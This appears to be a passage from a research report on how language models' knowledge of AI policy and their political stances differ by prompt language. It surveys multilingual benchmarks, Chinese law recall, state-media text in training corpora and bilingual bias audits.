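The model knows all four leaders in at least one language but only leader A in both, so total coverage is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Smooth coverage gives credit for partial knowledge by averaging the last column: (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 4, or about 0.44. Accuracy is 75 per cent in English and 63 per cent in Japanese, which looks like a small loss. Total coverage shows that three of the four leaders did not carry over. (Neither measure is the same as coverage of a source key.)

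Across all seven languages, GPT-4's total coverage ranged from 28 per cent for leaders to 63 per cent for World Heritage sites, while the other models mostly stayed below 10 per cent. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 only one of the four wordings, so the three-out-of-four rule cannot have applied to it and its scores are only loosely comparable with the others. The measure is also strict, because one weak language, such as Hindi for Llama 2, can bring the whole score close to zero.

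### Results on 2026 models

A model may do worse in Chinese because it reads Chinese less well, or because it finds less knowledge that way. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two. They tested 79 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two kinds of question in English and 13 other languages. One kind needed no local knowledge, and the other came from local exams and similar sources. The difference between the languages on the first kind measures skill in the language. Subtracting it from the difference on the second kind should leave the effect of language on access to local knowledge:

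knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

For Chinese, the average general gap was −0.44, in favour of English, and the local gap was +0.48, in favour of Chinese. The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the general gap, or 0.92. These figures are in log-odds, and a gain of 0.48 would raise a model from 50 per cent correct to about 62. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98 per cent of the model-language combinations that Zhang and colleagues show, including many where English still gave more correct answers. The advantage of asking in Chinese was largest for models built in China.

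Poor translation alone could produce a positive knowledge gap, because the general questions were translated from English into the local language and the local questions were translated into English. Native speakers removed badly translated local questions, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. The Japanese set also has only 73 local questions, compared with 1,000 each for Chinese and Korean.

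The newest and largest test is from Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams, and sorts them by how far the answer depends on a place. Applied to AI policy, the four types would look like this:

- The meaning of "red-teaming" is the same everywhere.
- Whether a company must label AI-generated images depends on the country.
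- The date on which South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect is a fact about one country that English sources record widely.
- The number of questions that companies sent to the Korean ministry's help desk is a fact that appears mainly in Korean.

The last two types show the effect of language most clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Widely documented facts, local language | Same, in English | Facts mainly in local sources, local language | Same, in English |
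|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 81.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 77.9 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.7 | 72.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

On questions tied to a region, all four frontier models did better in the local language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, but 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and nobody checked all of its translations, so part of the frontier models' local advantage may again come from translation. The open-weight models' English advantage is more convincing because they did better in English despite any flaws in the translations.

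Asking in a different language cannot help if the model never learned the fact. On 13.6 per cent of the questions about regional facts, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions.

### Reciting Chinese law

An answer about Chinese AI law has to name the right law, in the version now in force, and preferably the right article. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of recall on all 306 Chinese national statutes. With older versions included, the collection has 424 texts, divided into 64,849 entries, down to the level of the subparagraph.

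In one task, the model received the text of a provision with the name and date of the law, and had to identify the article, paragraph and subparagraph. In the other, it received the number and had to recite the text. The ten models were DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Qwen2.5-Max, Doubao-1.5-Pro, o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, named the correct article most often, 58.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.1 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 55.8 and Qwen 24.1, and all the American models scored lower. On average, the models were about a third as accurate at naming the paragraph as at naming the article. If errors were independent, an answer that cited three articles at Doubao's rate would have all three right about one time in five.

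Xu and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's mistakes when it recited the law. Sometimes it mixed in text from other articles, changed a few words in a way that altered the legal meaning, or invented a provision. It also gave text from an outdated version or the wrong article, and sometimes refused to recite a publicly available law. A confident recital of an outdated version is perhaps the hardest of these errors to notice, because the text was once genuine and a reader might still find it online.

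Web search does not fully solve this problem. In preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues found that models were still weak at finding the right provision, partly because several versions of a law circulate online.

Doubao had been best at naming articles, but it did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at legal analysis. On 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had selected as guidance, Gemini scored 84.8 out of 100 and Doubao scored 71.5. Gemini gave these scores itself, but DeepSeek-R1 ranked the models in the same order when it acted as judge.

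CLAW leaves out State Council regulations and departmental rules, but the internet regulator's own rules and standards govern Chinese chatbots most directly. Models probably recite these no more accurately than national statutes, which are among the most copied legal texts in China, but nobody seems to have checked. The ten models tested all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

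### Memorising, understanding and applying policy

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of documents, including policies from the State Council's online library. Its benchmark has about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy at three levels. Memorising questions are about dates, terms and organisations. Understanding questions are about a policy's aims, the people it affects and the institutions involved. Applying questions require a model to work out what follows from the policy in a given case.

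The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 11 models, which included GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Level | Chinese policy | US policy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 41.8% to 62.0% | 46.4% to 59.3% |
| Understanding | 55.5% to 62.9% | 57.7% to 69.0% |
| Applying | 68.5% to 80.3% | 66.4% to 77.0% |

Bao and colleagues suggest that models can apply policies they do not remember because post-training improves reasoning more than exact recall. A simpler explanation is that many applying questions supply the facts. One gives the cost of a disaster relief project, the federal share and a percentage increase, and asks what the local government pays. A model can solve it by arithmetic without having seen the policy. The scoring is also more generous at this level, because model judges can give open answers partial credit, while answers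 at the first two levels are marked right or wrong.

One typical error in Chinese was to confuse *jiandu* (监督, "supervision") with *jianguan* (监管, "regulation"). In an account of AI law, this could misdescribe a body that watches over companies as one that sets binding rules for them. Ten of the 11 models did better on American policy than on Chinese policy, but the questions about each country were in different languages, so the test cannot show whether the country or the language caused the difference.

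The results suggest that the analyst would do better to paste the text of a law into the chatbot before asking what it means for a company. The models are weakest at recall, and this removes the need for it, although they can still misread the text.

### Which language should the analyst use?

With a current frontier model, the local language is the better first choice for facts that appear mainly in local sources. With an open-weight model, English is more likely to work, even for questions about China or Korea. So the analyst has to know which model a product uses, and many products don't make this clear.

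Asking in both languages is safer than choosing one. Of the regional questions that frontier models in INCLUDE-2.0 got right in only one language, 27 to 39 per cent were right only in English, so an analyst who switched entirely to Korean would lose some correct answers. If the two answers differ, the analyst knows what to check, but answers that agree may still share an error. Changing the language can also change an answer's political stance. In either language, the analyst should ask for the document's original title and date, then find the current text in an official database.

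## State media in Chinese-language training text

When a model answers a question in Chinese, it draws more heavily on the Chinese text in its training data, so the answer depends partly on who wrote that text. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers study open datasets instead. Many of these come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Its June 2026 archive alone holds 2.10 billion pages.

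### What the corpora contain and miss

Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese differ widely. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that Chinese has almost the same share of all pages as English, but a far smaller share on the million most visited sites.

| Language | All web pages | Million most visited sites |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20.08% | 21.77% |
| Chinese | 19.04% | 2.77% |
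| Japanese | 2.23% | 2.93% |
| Korean | 0.87% | 1.62% |

W3Techs, which counts whole sites instead of pages, puts Chinese at only 1.1 per cent, down from 2.8 per cent about a decade earlier.

No corpus reproduces the web's proportions exactly. Common Crawl respects site owners' requests not to be crawled and limits its load on servers, so it takes relatively little from the largest sites. This probably leaves out a larger share of Chinese text than of English, because a few large platforms carry much of China's public discussion. Corpus builders then filter the crawled text. FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, has more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while its companion FineWeb-2 has just over 3 trillion words in all other languages combined.

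CulturaX, another corpus made from Common Crawl, has 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages and includes about 189 million Chinese documents. Very little of this is about policy. The ten sites that supply the most Chinese documents include one about hairdressing, a travel agency, a blog platform for programmers and a forum on military affairs. Another belongs to CNKI, a large database of academic journals that charges for most articles. A crawler would usually save at most a title and summary, and a journal article such as Weng's on AI accidents could easily be missing.

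Many Chinese experts also publish through accounts inside the WeChat app, which crawlers seldom reach. When the authorities deleted Lao Dongyan's posts on the digital identity system, only crawlers that had already copied them could have preserved them. The size of these gaps is hard to estimate because the corpus doesn't record which pages are missing. Official news is easier to collect because it is usually free to read and stays online.

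### Pages from state outlets

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles. These articles made up a large part of the corpus in some smaller languages, as much as 17.8 per cent in Uyghur and 8.3 per cent in Turkmen. They made up only 0.2 per cent in Chinese, because there is so much other Chinese text.

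English training text also contains state media, though it makes up well under 1 per cent of the pages. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of these state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The rest came from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Most of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets blocked the crawlers, not because controlled outlets published more. Li and colleagues used 2025 labels for every year, which count the American agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

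China's state outlets account for 2.35 million of the English pages and only 419,000 pages in all other languages, including Chinese. An analyst who asks in English therefore doesn't avoid Chinese state media, although there is far more English text from other sources.

The 0.2 per cent figure for Chinese covers only pages on the outlets' own sites. It leaves out official articles that companies or local portals have copied, and official phrases that other writers have adopted. Researchers have to search for the wording to find those.

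### Official wording in CulturaX

Waight, Yang and colleagues put together two collections of state-coordinated media for the first of six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026). One has about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or other central bodies. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

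They compared both collections with the Chinese documents in CulturaX by counting the five-word sequences that two texts share. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the measure is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)

If an official article has 100 such sequences, a web page has 400, and they share 40, the similarity is 40 ÷ √(100 × 400), or 0.2, which is just enough to count as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that copying explained the overlap in 86 per cent of them, and the other in 95 per cent.

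More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of Chinese-language CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. For soccer and the weather, the share was close to the overall average. A model trained on this corpus therefore gets a good deal of its information about the Party's leaders from text in the Party's own words.

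Only 12 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery maker, as well as one for reading fiction. Most matched pages shared only some passages with an official text, and many had no single subject. Waight and colleagues think that the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than direct reprinting does. A matched page therefore contains official wording but is not necessarily state news.

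The study's best-known figure is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school of one author's university, repeated it when the paper came out. But the comparison uses two different measures. The 1.64 per cent covers any page with official wording, while the figure for Wikipedia, 0.04 per cent, covers only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found it in 0.13 per cent of documents, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common. (Government and court websites do supply 41 times as many documents as Wikipedia's site, but this is a separate count.)

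### Phrases that models can complete from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the second study looked for signs that their models had been trained on the same text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

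The score was the number of characters that had to be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's ending into the real one, divided by the length of the longer ending. A phrase counted as memorised if its score was below 0.4. For example, if the longer ending has 25 characters and the model's version needs eight changes, the score is 0.32 and the phrase counts as memorised.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, so even these low rates are good evidence that that text included official material, though they don't show how much.

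Official Chinese is full of set phrases, so a model might guess an ending without having learned from the document. The researchers checked this by counting the ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Of the ordinary openings, 44 per cent had only one ending, compared with 6 per cent of the official ones, so the official phrases were harder to guess. The models also completed a few randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which would be difficult if they knew only slogans.

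### Extra training on scripted news

Memorising a phrase need not change what a model says about China. The third study tested this with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had learned from very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that the state had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
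- ordinary CulturaX documents with little or no official wording

Each set supplied 64,000 training examples, and the researchers saved a version of the model after every 6,400. They then gave all the versions the same post-training, mostly in English, to enable them to answer questions. They asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and compared its answers with those of a Llama model trained without the extra Chinese text. GPT-4o judged which of the two answers was more favourable to China. If the models did not differ, each would be chosen half the time.

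After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new version won almost 80 per cent of the comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on all 64,000 scripted examples, the model answered that China was a democratic country. The version trained on unscripted news also answered that China was not an autocracy, but described its political system as a hybrid. The version trained on ordinary web text still answered that China was autocratic.

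The other two sets also made answers more favourable, though less so than the scripted articles. The comparison with matched news is the most useful because it shows that the script had an effect beyond the choice of topic. But the result for ordinary web text shows that more Chinese training text alone can make a model's answers more favourable to Beijing, even when the researchers have removed the pages with recognisable official wording.

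The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, in line with how many written characters each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. Models may therefore repeat more of the official Chinese line when asked about China in Japanese than in Korean, though nobody has tested this on questions about AI.

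This is the only one of the six experiments in which the researchers controlled what a model learned from, but it differs from commercial training in important ways. Llama learned from the official text last, and models tend to be influenced more by recent text. The researchers also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, to save computing power. The effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which matters because commercial developers may well do some of their post-training in Chinese. The main results held on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the 80 per cent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, and the equivalent figure for ChatGPT is unknown.

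### The same questions in Chinese and English

If official text has this effect on commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, such as whether a leader was a dictator or whether an institution represented the people. They translated the answers so that both answers to a question were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer was originally in, then chose the one more favourable to its subject.

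For the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese-language answer 75.3 per cent of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Although some answers about other countries were clearly more favourable in Chinese and others in English, GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

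The researchers then used model judges to cover more models and questions. The judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 68.8 per cent of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had the bigger gap. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Those about Russia and North Korea were often more favourable in Chinese, which fits the friendlier coverage both countries get in China's media. Correcting the judges' errors against a sample of human ratings changed the results very little.

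People might rarely ask opinion questions like these, so the fifth study used 822 real ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model's answers were again more favourable in Chinese. In a wider sample of political conversations in Chinese, half the users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 30 per cent wanted information or an opinion. Some of the official wording may therefore end up in documents that people publish under their own names.

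### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the same thing happens outside China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language, so that one country's media supply much of the text in that language. Japan was included but South Korea was not, perhaps because North Koreans also speak Korean.

The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the two were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

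The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It did not appear when they asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, so the models were not just more polite in some languages. But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Several have small languages with little text online, for example, which a model may handle less well. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supply over 8 per cent of Turkmen text, which makes the media explanation more plausible for Turkmenistan. For large languages such as Vietnamese, more of the influence would have to come through copied and imitated text, as it seems to in Chinese.

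### The same tests on models from 2026

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the commercial models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and that the companies have since retired most of them. They therefore repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published the results on a website.

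All the newer models were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across the 37 countries plus China, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89. A value of −1 would mean a perfect relation between less press freedom and more favourable answers, and 0 would mean no relation. Statistically, press freedom can account for about 79 per cent of the differences between countries (the square of −0.89). The correlation doesn't show how large those differences are, or what causes them.

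The newer models completed many more of the official phrases than the old ones did. Larger models usually memorise more, but the test had also changed. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the researchers now count a match anywhere in a model's reply, not just at the start, and that they rescored the old models the same way. However, they let the new models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones, and told only the new models to continue the text without comment. Both changes make a match more likely, so part of the increase may come from the method. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable, and models still completed the official phrases at least as often.

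Refusals also complicate the results. *Model Audit* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the questions in at least one language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent. In the Nature paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. In the new tests, the researchers left out any question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that, for the questions on 37 countries, this removed 33.6 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. The scores for models that often refuse therefore cover only the questions they answered in both languages, which may be the less sensitive ones.

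The researchers haven't repeated the pretraining experiment on a model from 2026. The newer results show that the language gap persists, but they provide no new evidence on whether scripted news causes it.

### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six. Several other causes could produce at least part of the gap.

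Ordinary Chinese writers may simply be more positive about China than English-language writers are. The pretraining experiment suggests they are, because ordinary web text also made Llama more favourable, but it shows that scripted news has an additional effect. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from each. The two are hard to separate because censorship affects what ordinary people write and how long it stays online.

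A model could favour the government because its corpus contains official text or because censorship has removed criticism. The researchers count both as media control, but their experiment tested only the addition of official text. Testing the effect of missing criticism would require restoring deleted posts to a corpus and seeing whether the model's answers changed.

Post-training is another possible cause. A company might do most of its post-training in English, or tune the model to be more careful about Chinese politics when the user writes in Chinese. A model may also have learned to treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the reader is in China, and to adjust its answer to suit that reader. None of the controls rules out post-training as a cause in commercial models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model was more biased about Taiwan's status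 in English than in Chinese, which is the reverse of what the training-text explanation predicts.

Most of the results are also relative. If an answer is more favourable in Chinese than in English, the Chinese answer may be too favourable, the English one too critical, or both may be wrong. Political scientists broadly agree on the answers to some questions, such as whether China is an autocracy, but on other questions the test can't show which language gives the more accurate picture.

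The findings of the first two of the six studies are the hardest to dispute. Official wording is common in Chinese political text online, and commercial models have learned some of it. Based on the pretraining experiment, this text probably makes models' answers more favourable to the government. It is still unknown how much it contributes to the gap in a product such as ChatGPT.

### What this means for questions about AI policy

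None of the six studies measured anything about AI, so any conclusion about AI policy drawn from them is an inference. The first study used keywords for leaders, political institutions, the economy, soccer and the weather, and the later ones used questions about leaders, institutions and political systems. The scripted articles end in 2022 and the newest collection in CulturaX is from January 2023, so both predate China's AI Safety Governance Framework and every other document in the source key for China.

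It is reasonable to expect state media to influence how language models describe Xi's speech of July 2026. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that has few other sources. State media cover Xi's speeches heavily and repeat their key phrases. Chinese has many other sources, but official accounts of a leader's speech will probably outnumber independent ones.

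A technical standard from TC260 gets much less coverage, so the effect may be weaker there. Some evidence suggests that the effect can extend beyond politics. In a smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies also influence models' answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. Vaccination schedules are closer to AI rules than questions about dictators are, because someone can check an answer about either a schedule or a rule against a text.

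For an analyst who wants to know the Chinese government's position, more state-coordinated media in the training corpus could make a model's answers more precise. A speech by Xi is the primary source for what he has said, and a newspaper that prints it in full is a good copy. A model trained on many such copies may quote the speech more accurately than one trained on English commentary, and might even include the sentence about national security that English collections tend to leave out.

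Relying entirely on official accounts would lower an answer's coverage. Such an answer could correctly report Xi's speech, the regulator's 31 risks and the two positions from Framework 2.0. Its precision would be 1.0, but its coverage of the source key would be only 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, because it would leave out the scientists, the companies, the safety association and the state think tank. Critics such as Lao Dongyan aren't in the eight-position key, so the score would not show their absence.

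The answer might be worse in practice, because news for a general audience is more likely to cover Xi's speech than the regulator's standards. The model could then end up with several versions of one position.

If Xi's statement that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* appears on thousands of pages, a model may also repeat it as a fact about China without attributing it to him. The researchers worry about this kind of laundering, in which a government's words reappear as an apparently neutral summary. The sentence would be accurate if attributed to Xi, but without the attribution it implies that China is carrying out the policy, which Sheehan and Singer doubt. A scorer should therefore mark the two versions differently, and an analyst should ask the chatbot who made each claim.

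Web search may not correct this imbalance, because a search can also return state media. Li and colleagues gave four older models articles from state outlets, asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and compared the answers with Wikipedia's. State media articles reduced agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 combinations, raised it in two and made little difference in the rest. Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight combinations.

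The models' answers varied most between languages when each question came with English-language articles from one country's outlets. When the researchers mixed outlets from every country claiming the territory, the answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia even less. Territorial disputes are more polarised than most AI policy, and Wikipedia is only a rough standard for them. For a question about AI, an analyst could still ask for one search of official documents and another for the views of scientists, companies and critics, since a single search might return mostly official accounts.

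## The same political question asked in two or more languages

In bilingual audits, researchers check a chatbot by asking it many of the same questions in two languages, such as English and Chinese, and comparing the answers. *Red AI?* (Zhou and Zhang, 2023), an early example, tested GPT-3.5 and found that its English and Chinese answers disagreed more often about China than about the United States. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and later audits have better safeguards against false results.

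### How a bilingual audit works

In an audit, a model is given the same question in two languages, with everything else kept fixed. For example, it might agree in English but disagree in Chinese that American limits on China's access to advanced chips protect national security more than they stifle innovation. The change of language may have changed the model's position, but there are other possible causes.

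A model may answer the same question differently in two languages because of the translation. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so it can easily change what a question about AI safety means. Careful auditors have one person translate the statement into Chinese and another translate it back, and someone who reads both languages settles any differences.

Models also tend to agree with whatever they read. The auditor therefore asks about the reverse statement too, that the limits stifle innovation more than they protect security. If strong agreement scores +2 and strong disagreement −2, the model's position is:

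position = (score for the statement − score for its reverse) ÷ 2

A model that agrees with both the statement and its reverse, scoring +1 each time, gets (1 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0, which means its answers favor neither side. A model whose answers do favor the statement, agreeing with it and disagreeing with its reverse, gets (1 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.

A chatbot may answer differently when asked again, so auditors repeat each question, often with small changes to the surrounding words. This keeps them from mistaking a chance answer for a position. However, even 64 answers to one statement are evidence only about that statement.

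Finally, someone has to score the answers. Fixed options such as "agree" and "disagree" make this easy but don't reflect how people normally use chatbots. Free-text answers need human judges or a model judge. Human judges are slow and may disagree, while a model judge may be biased. Auditors therefore compare the model judge's scores with scores from people or from a second model from another country.

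Many audits still use only English. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a study that drew conclusions about Brazil used English prompts.

### Eleven models on tensions between the United States and China

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful of these audits. The researchers have since updated it with models from 2026. They used a statement and its reverse on each of seven topics: Taiwan, tariffs, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme), chip restrictions and alternatives to the dollar. Each model answered each version 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 answers. The scoring scale runs from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United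 States).

All 11 models moved towards China in Mandarin, by between 0.49 and 1.32 points, with an average of 0.84. The table gives the average positions by the developer's country. Its figures for each language are calculated from the published scores.

| Developer's country | English | Mandarin | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (5 models) | −0.22 | −1.27 | −0.75 |
| United States (5 models) | +0.47 | −0.23 | +0.12 |
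| France (1 model) | +0.29 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The American models scored almost the same in Mandarin as the Chinese models did in English. Across both languages, all five Chinese models leaned towards China, from −0.35 for GLM 5.1 to −1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the American models ranged from −0.28 to +0.52. In English, though, four of the five Chinese models were within 0.2 points of neutral, and only DeepSeek leaned clearly towards China. The audit covered only one or two models per company, so it can't separate the effect of a developer's country from the effect of the company's own choices.

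The move of 0.84 points could arise because models behave differently in any language other than English. They may understand it less well, or their developers may have tuned them less carefully in it. To check this, Guey and colleagues put the same statements in Portuguese, a language not associated with either side of these disputes. The average move towards China was only 0.12 points, a seventh of the move in Mandarin, and three of the 11 models did not move towards China at all. Most of the effect is therefore specific to Mandarin. However, Portuguese shares an alphabet and many words with English, so Japanese or Korean would be a harder test.

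Guey and colleagues think the Mandarin effect probably comes from Chinese training text, as the experiments in Nature suggest. Their own audit shows only an association, since they did not change any model's training data.

Every model moved towards China on average, but not on every topic, so an analyst can't correct a Mandarin answer by subtracting a fixed amount. On chip restrictions, the topic closest to AI policy, six models moved towards China, four moved towards the United States and one didn't move. Grok 4.3 went from +0.97 in English to +1.76 in Mandarin on chips, but from +0.20 to −1.79 on the South China Sea.

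Some of the movement may also be confusion. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.00 in Mandarin on three topics without giving any neutral answers, so its answers to the statements and their reverses must have cancelled out. The model may only have become more willing to agree with everything. Yet its fall from +1.23 in English to zero in Mandarin on the Belt and Road Initiative counts as a move towards China. Such confusion can't explain the results for most of the Chinese models, four of which scored below −1 in Mandarin.

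The translations aren't perfect either. The English statement on Xinjiang mentions "genuine human rights concerns", but the Chinese version leaves out "genuine". If anything, this makes the American side easier to accept in Chinese, so it can't explain a shift towards China's side.

### Sixty issues in writing tasks

Lim and Röttger used requests closer to real ones, such as a letter to a boss, the plot of a novel or the outline of a report, instead of asking models to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", which people seldom do. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined these with 100 types of request, three framings and two languages to produce 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

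Human annotators labelled 500 of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest, because it agreed with the annotators more often than the other model judges did. The table shows the percentage of texts on Chinese issues that were wholly or mostly favourable and the percentage that were wholly or mostly critical.

| Model | Favourable, English | Favourable, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
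|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 12.8 | 39.0 | 27.1 | 10.8 |

All four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones in English, but only Llama did so in Chinese. Neutral texts were the largest group in both languages, at 43 to 58 per cent.

The study has no third language, but the American issues offer a partial test of whether models are more positive in Chinese on every topic. Models wrote more favourably about American issues in Chinese too, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with 10 to 26 points for the Chinese issues.

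The results on American issues are otherwise hard to interpret, because a text that favours its topic does not always favour the United States. The topics include the partnership between China and Russia against the United States, and China's report on American human rights. The two Chinese models became much more critical in Chinese, with the critical share rising from about 19 to 30 per cent, while the two American models became slightly less critical.

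Overall, the language of the prompt affected answers slightly more than the developer's country did. Lim and Röttger's score for the difference, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances, was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for country. Language mattered most on Chinese issues, including China's push for technological self-reliance, the closest of the 60 issues to AI policy. All four models tested are now old.

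### Four disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English

If models simply took the side of the country whose language they read, a question in Japanese should bring a Japanese answer. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, found that it rarely did. They asked about four disputes:

- whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history
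- who owns the islets that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima
- the "comfort women", whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War
- who owns the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu

The researchers wrote four types of question about each dispute in four languages, for a total of 64 questions. They put these to GPT-4 and to four small models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States, and people classified the answers.

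Answers to questions in Korean often favoured Korea, while answers to questions in Chinese favoured China less consistently. Many answers to questions in Japanese were neutral or took Korea's side. Across the Korean and Chinese models, 13 of 24 answers to questions in Korean supported Korea in its disputes, but only 7 of 24 answers to questions in Japanese supported Japan in its disputes. Even the Japanese model's answers were divided between the Korean and Japanese views. Press freedom can't explain the difference between Korea and Japan, because both have a fairly free press.

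These numbers are small, and the models contradicted themselves. When asked about the Senkaku islands in Japanese, the Chinese model supported Japan in an open answer and a true-or-false question, but it supported China when it had to judge as a historian or choose between the two countries. The true-or-false questions had no reversed version, so a model that tends to agree with statements could appear to support one side. The study is better evidence against a simple rule than for any particular pattern.

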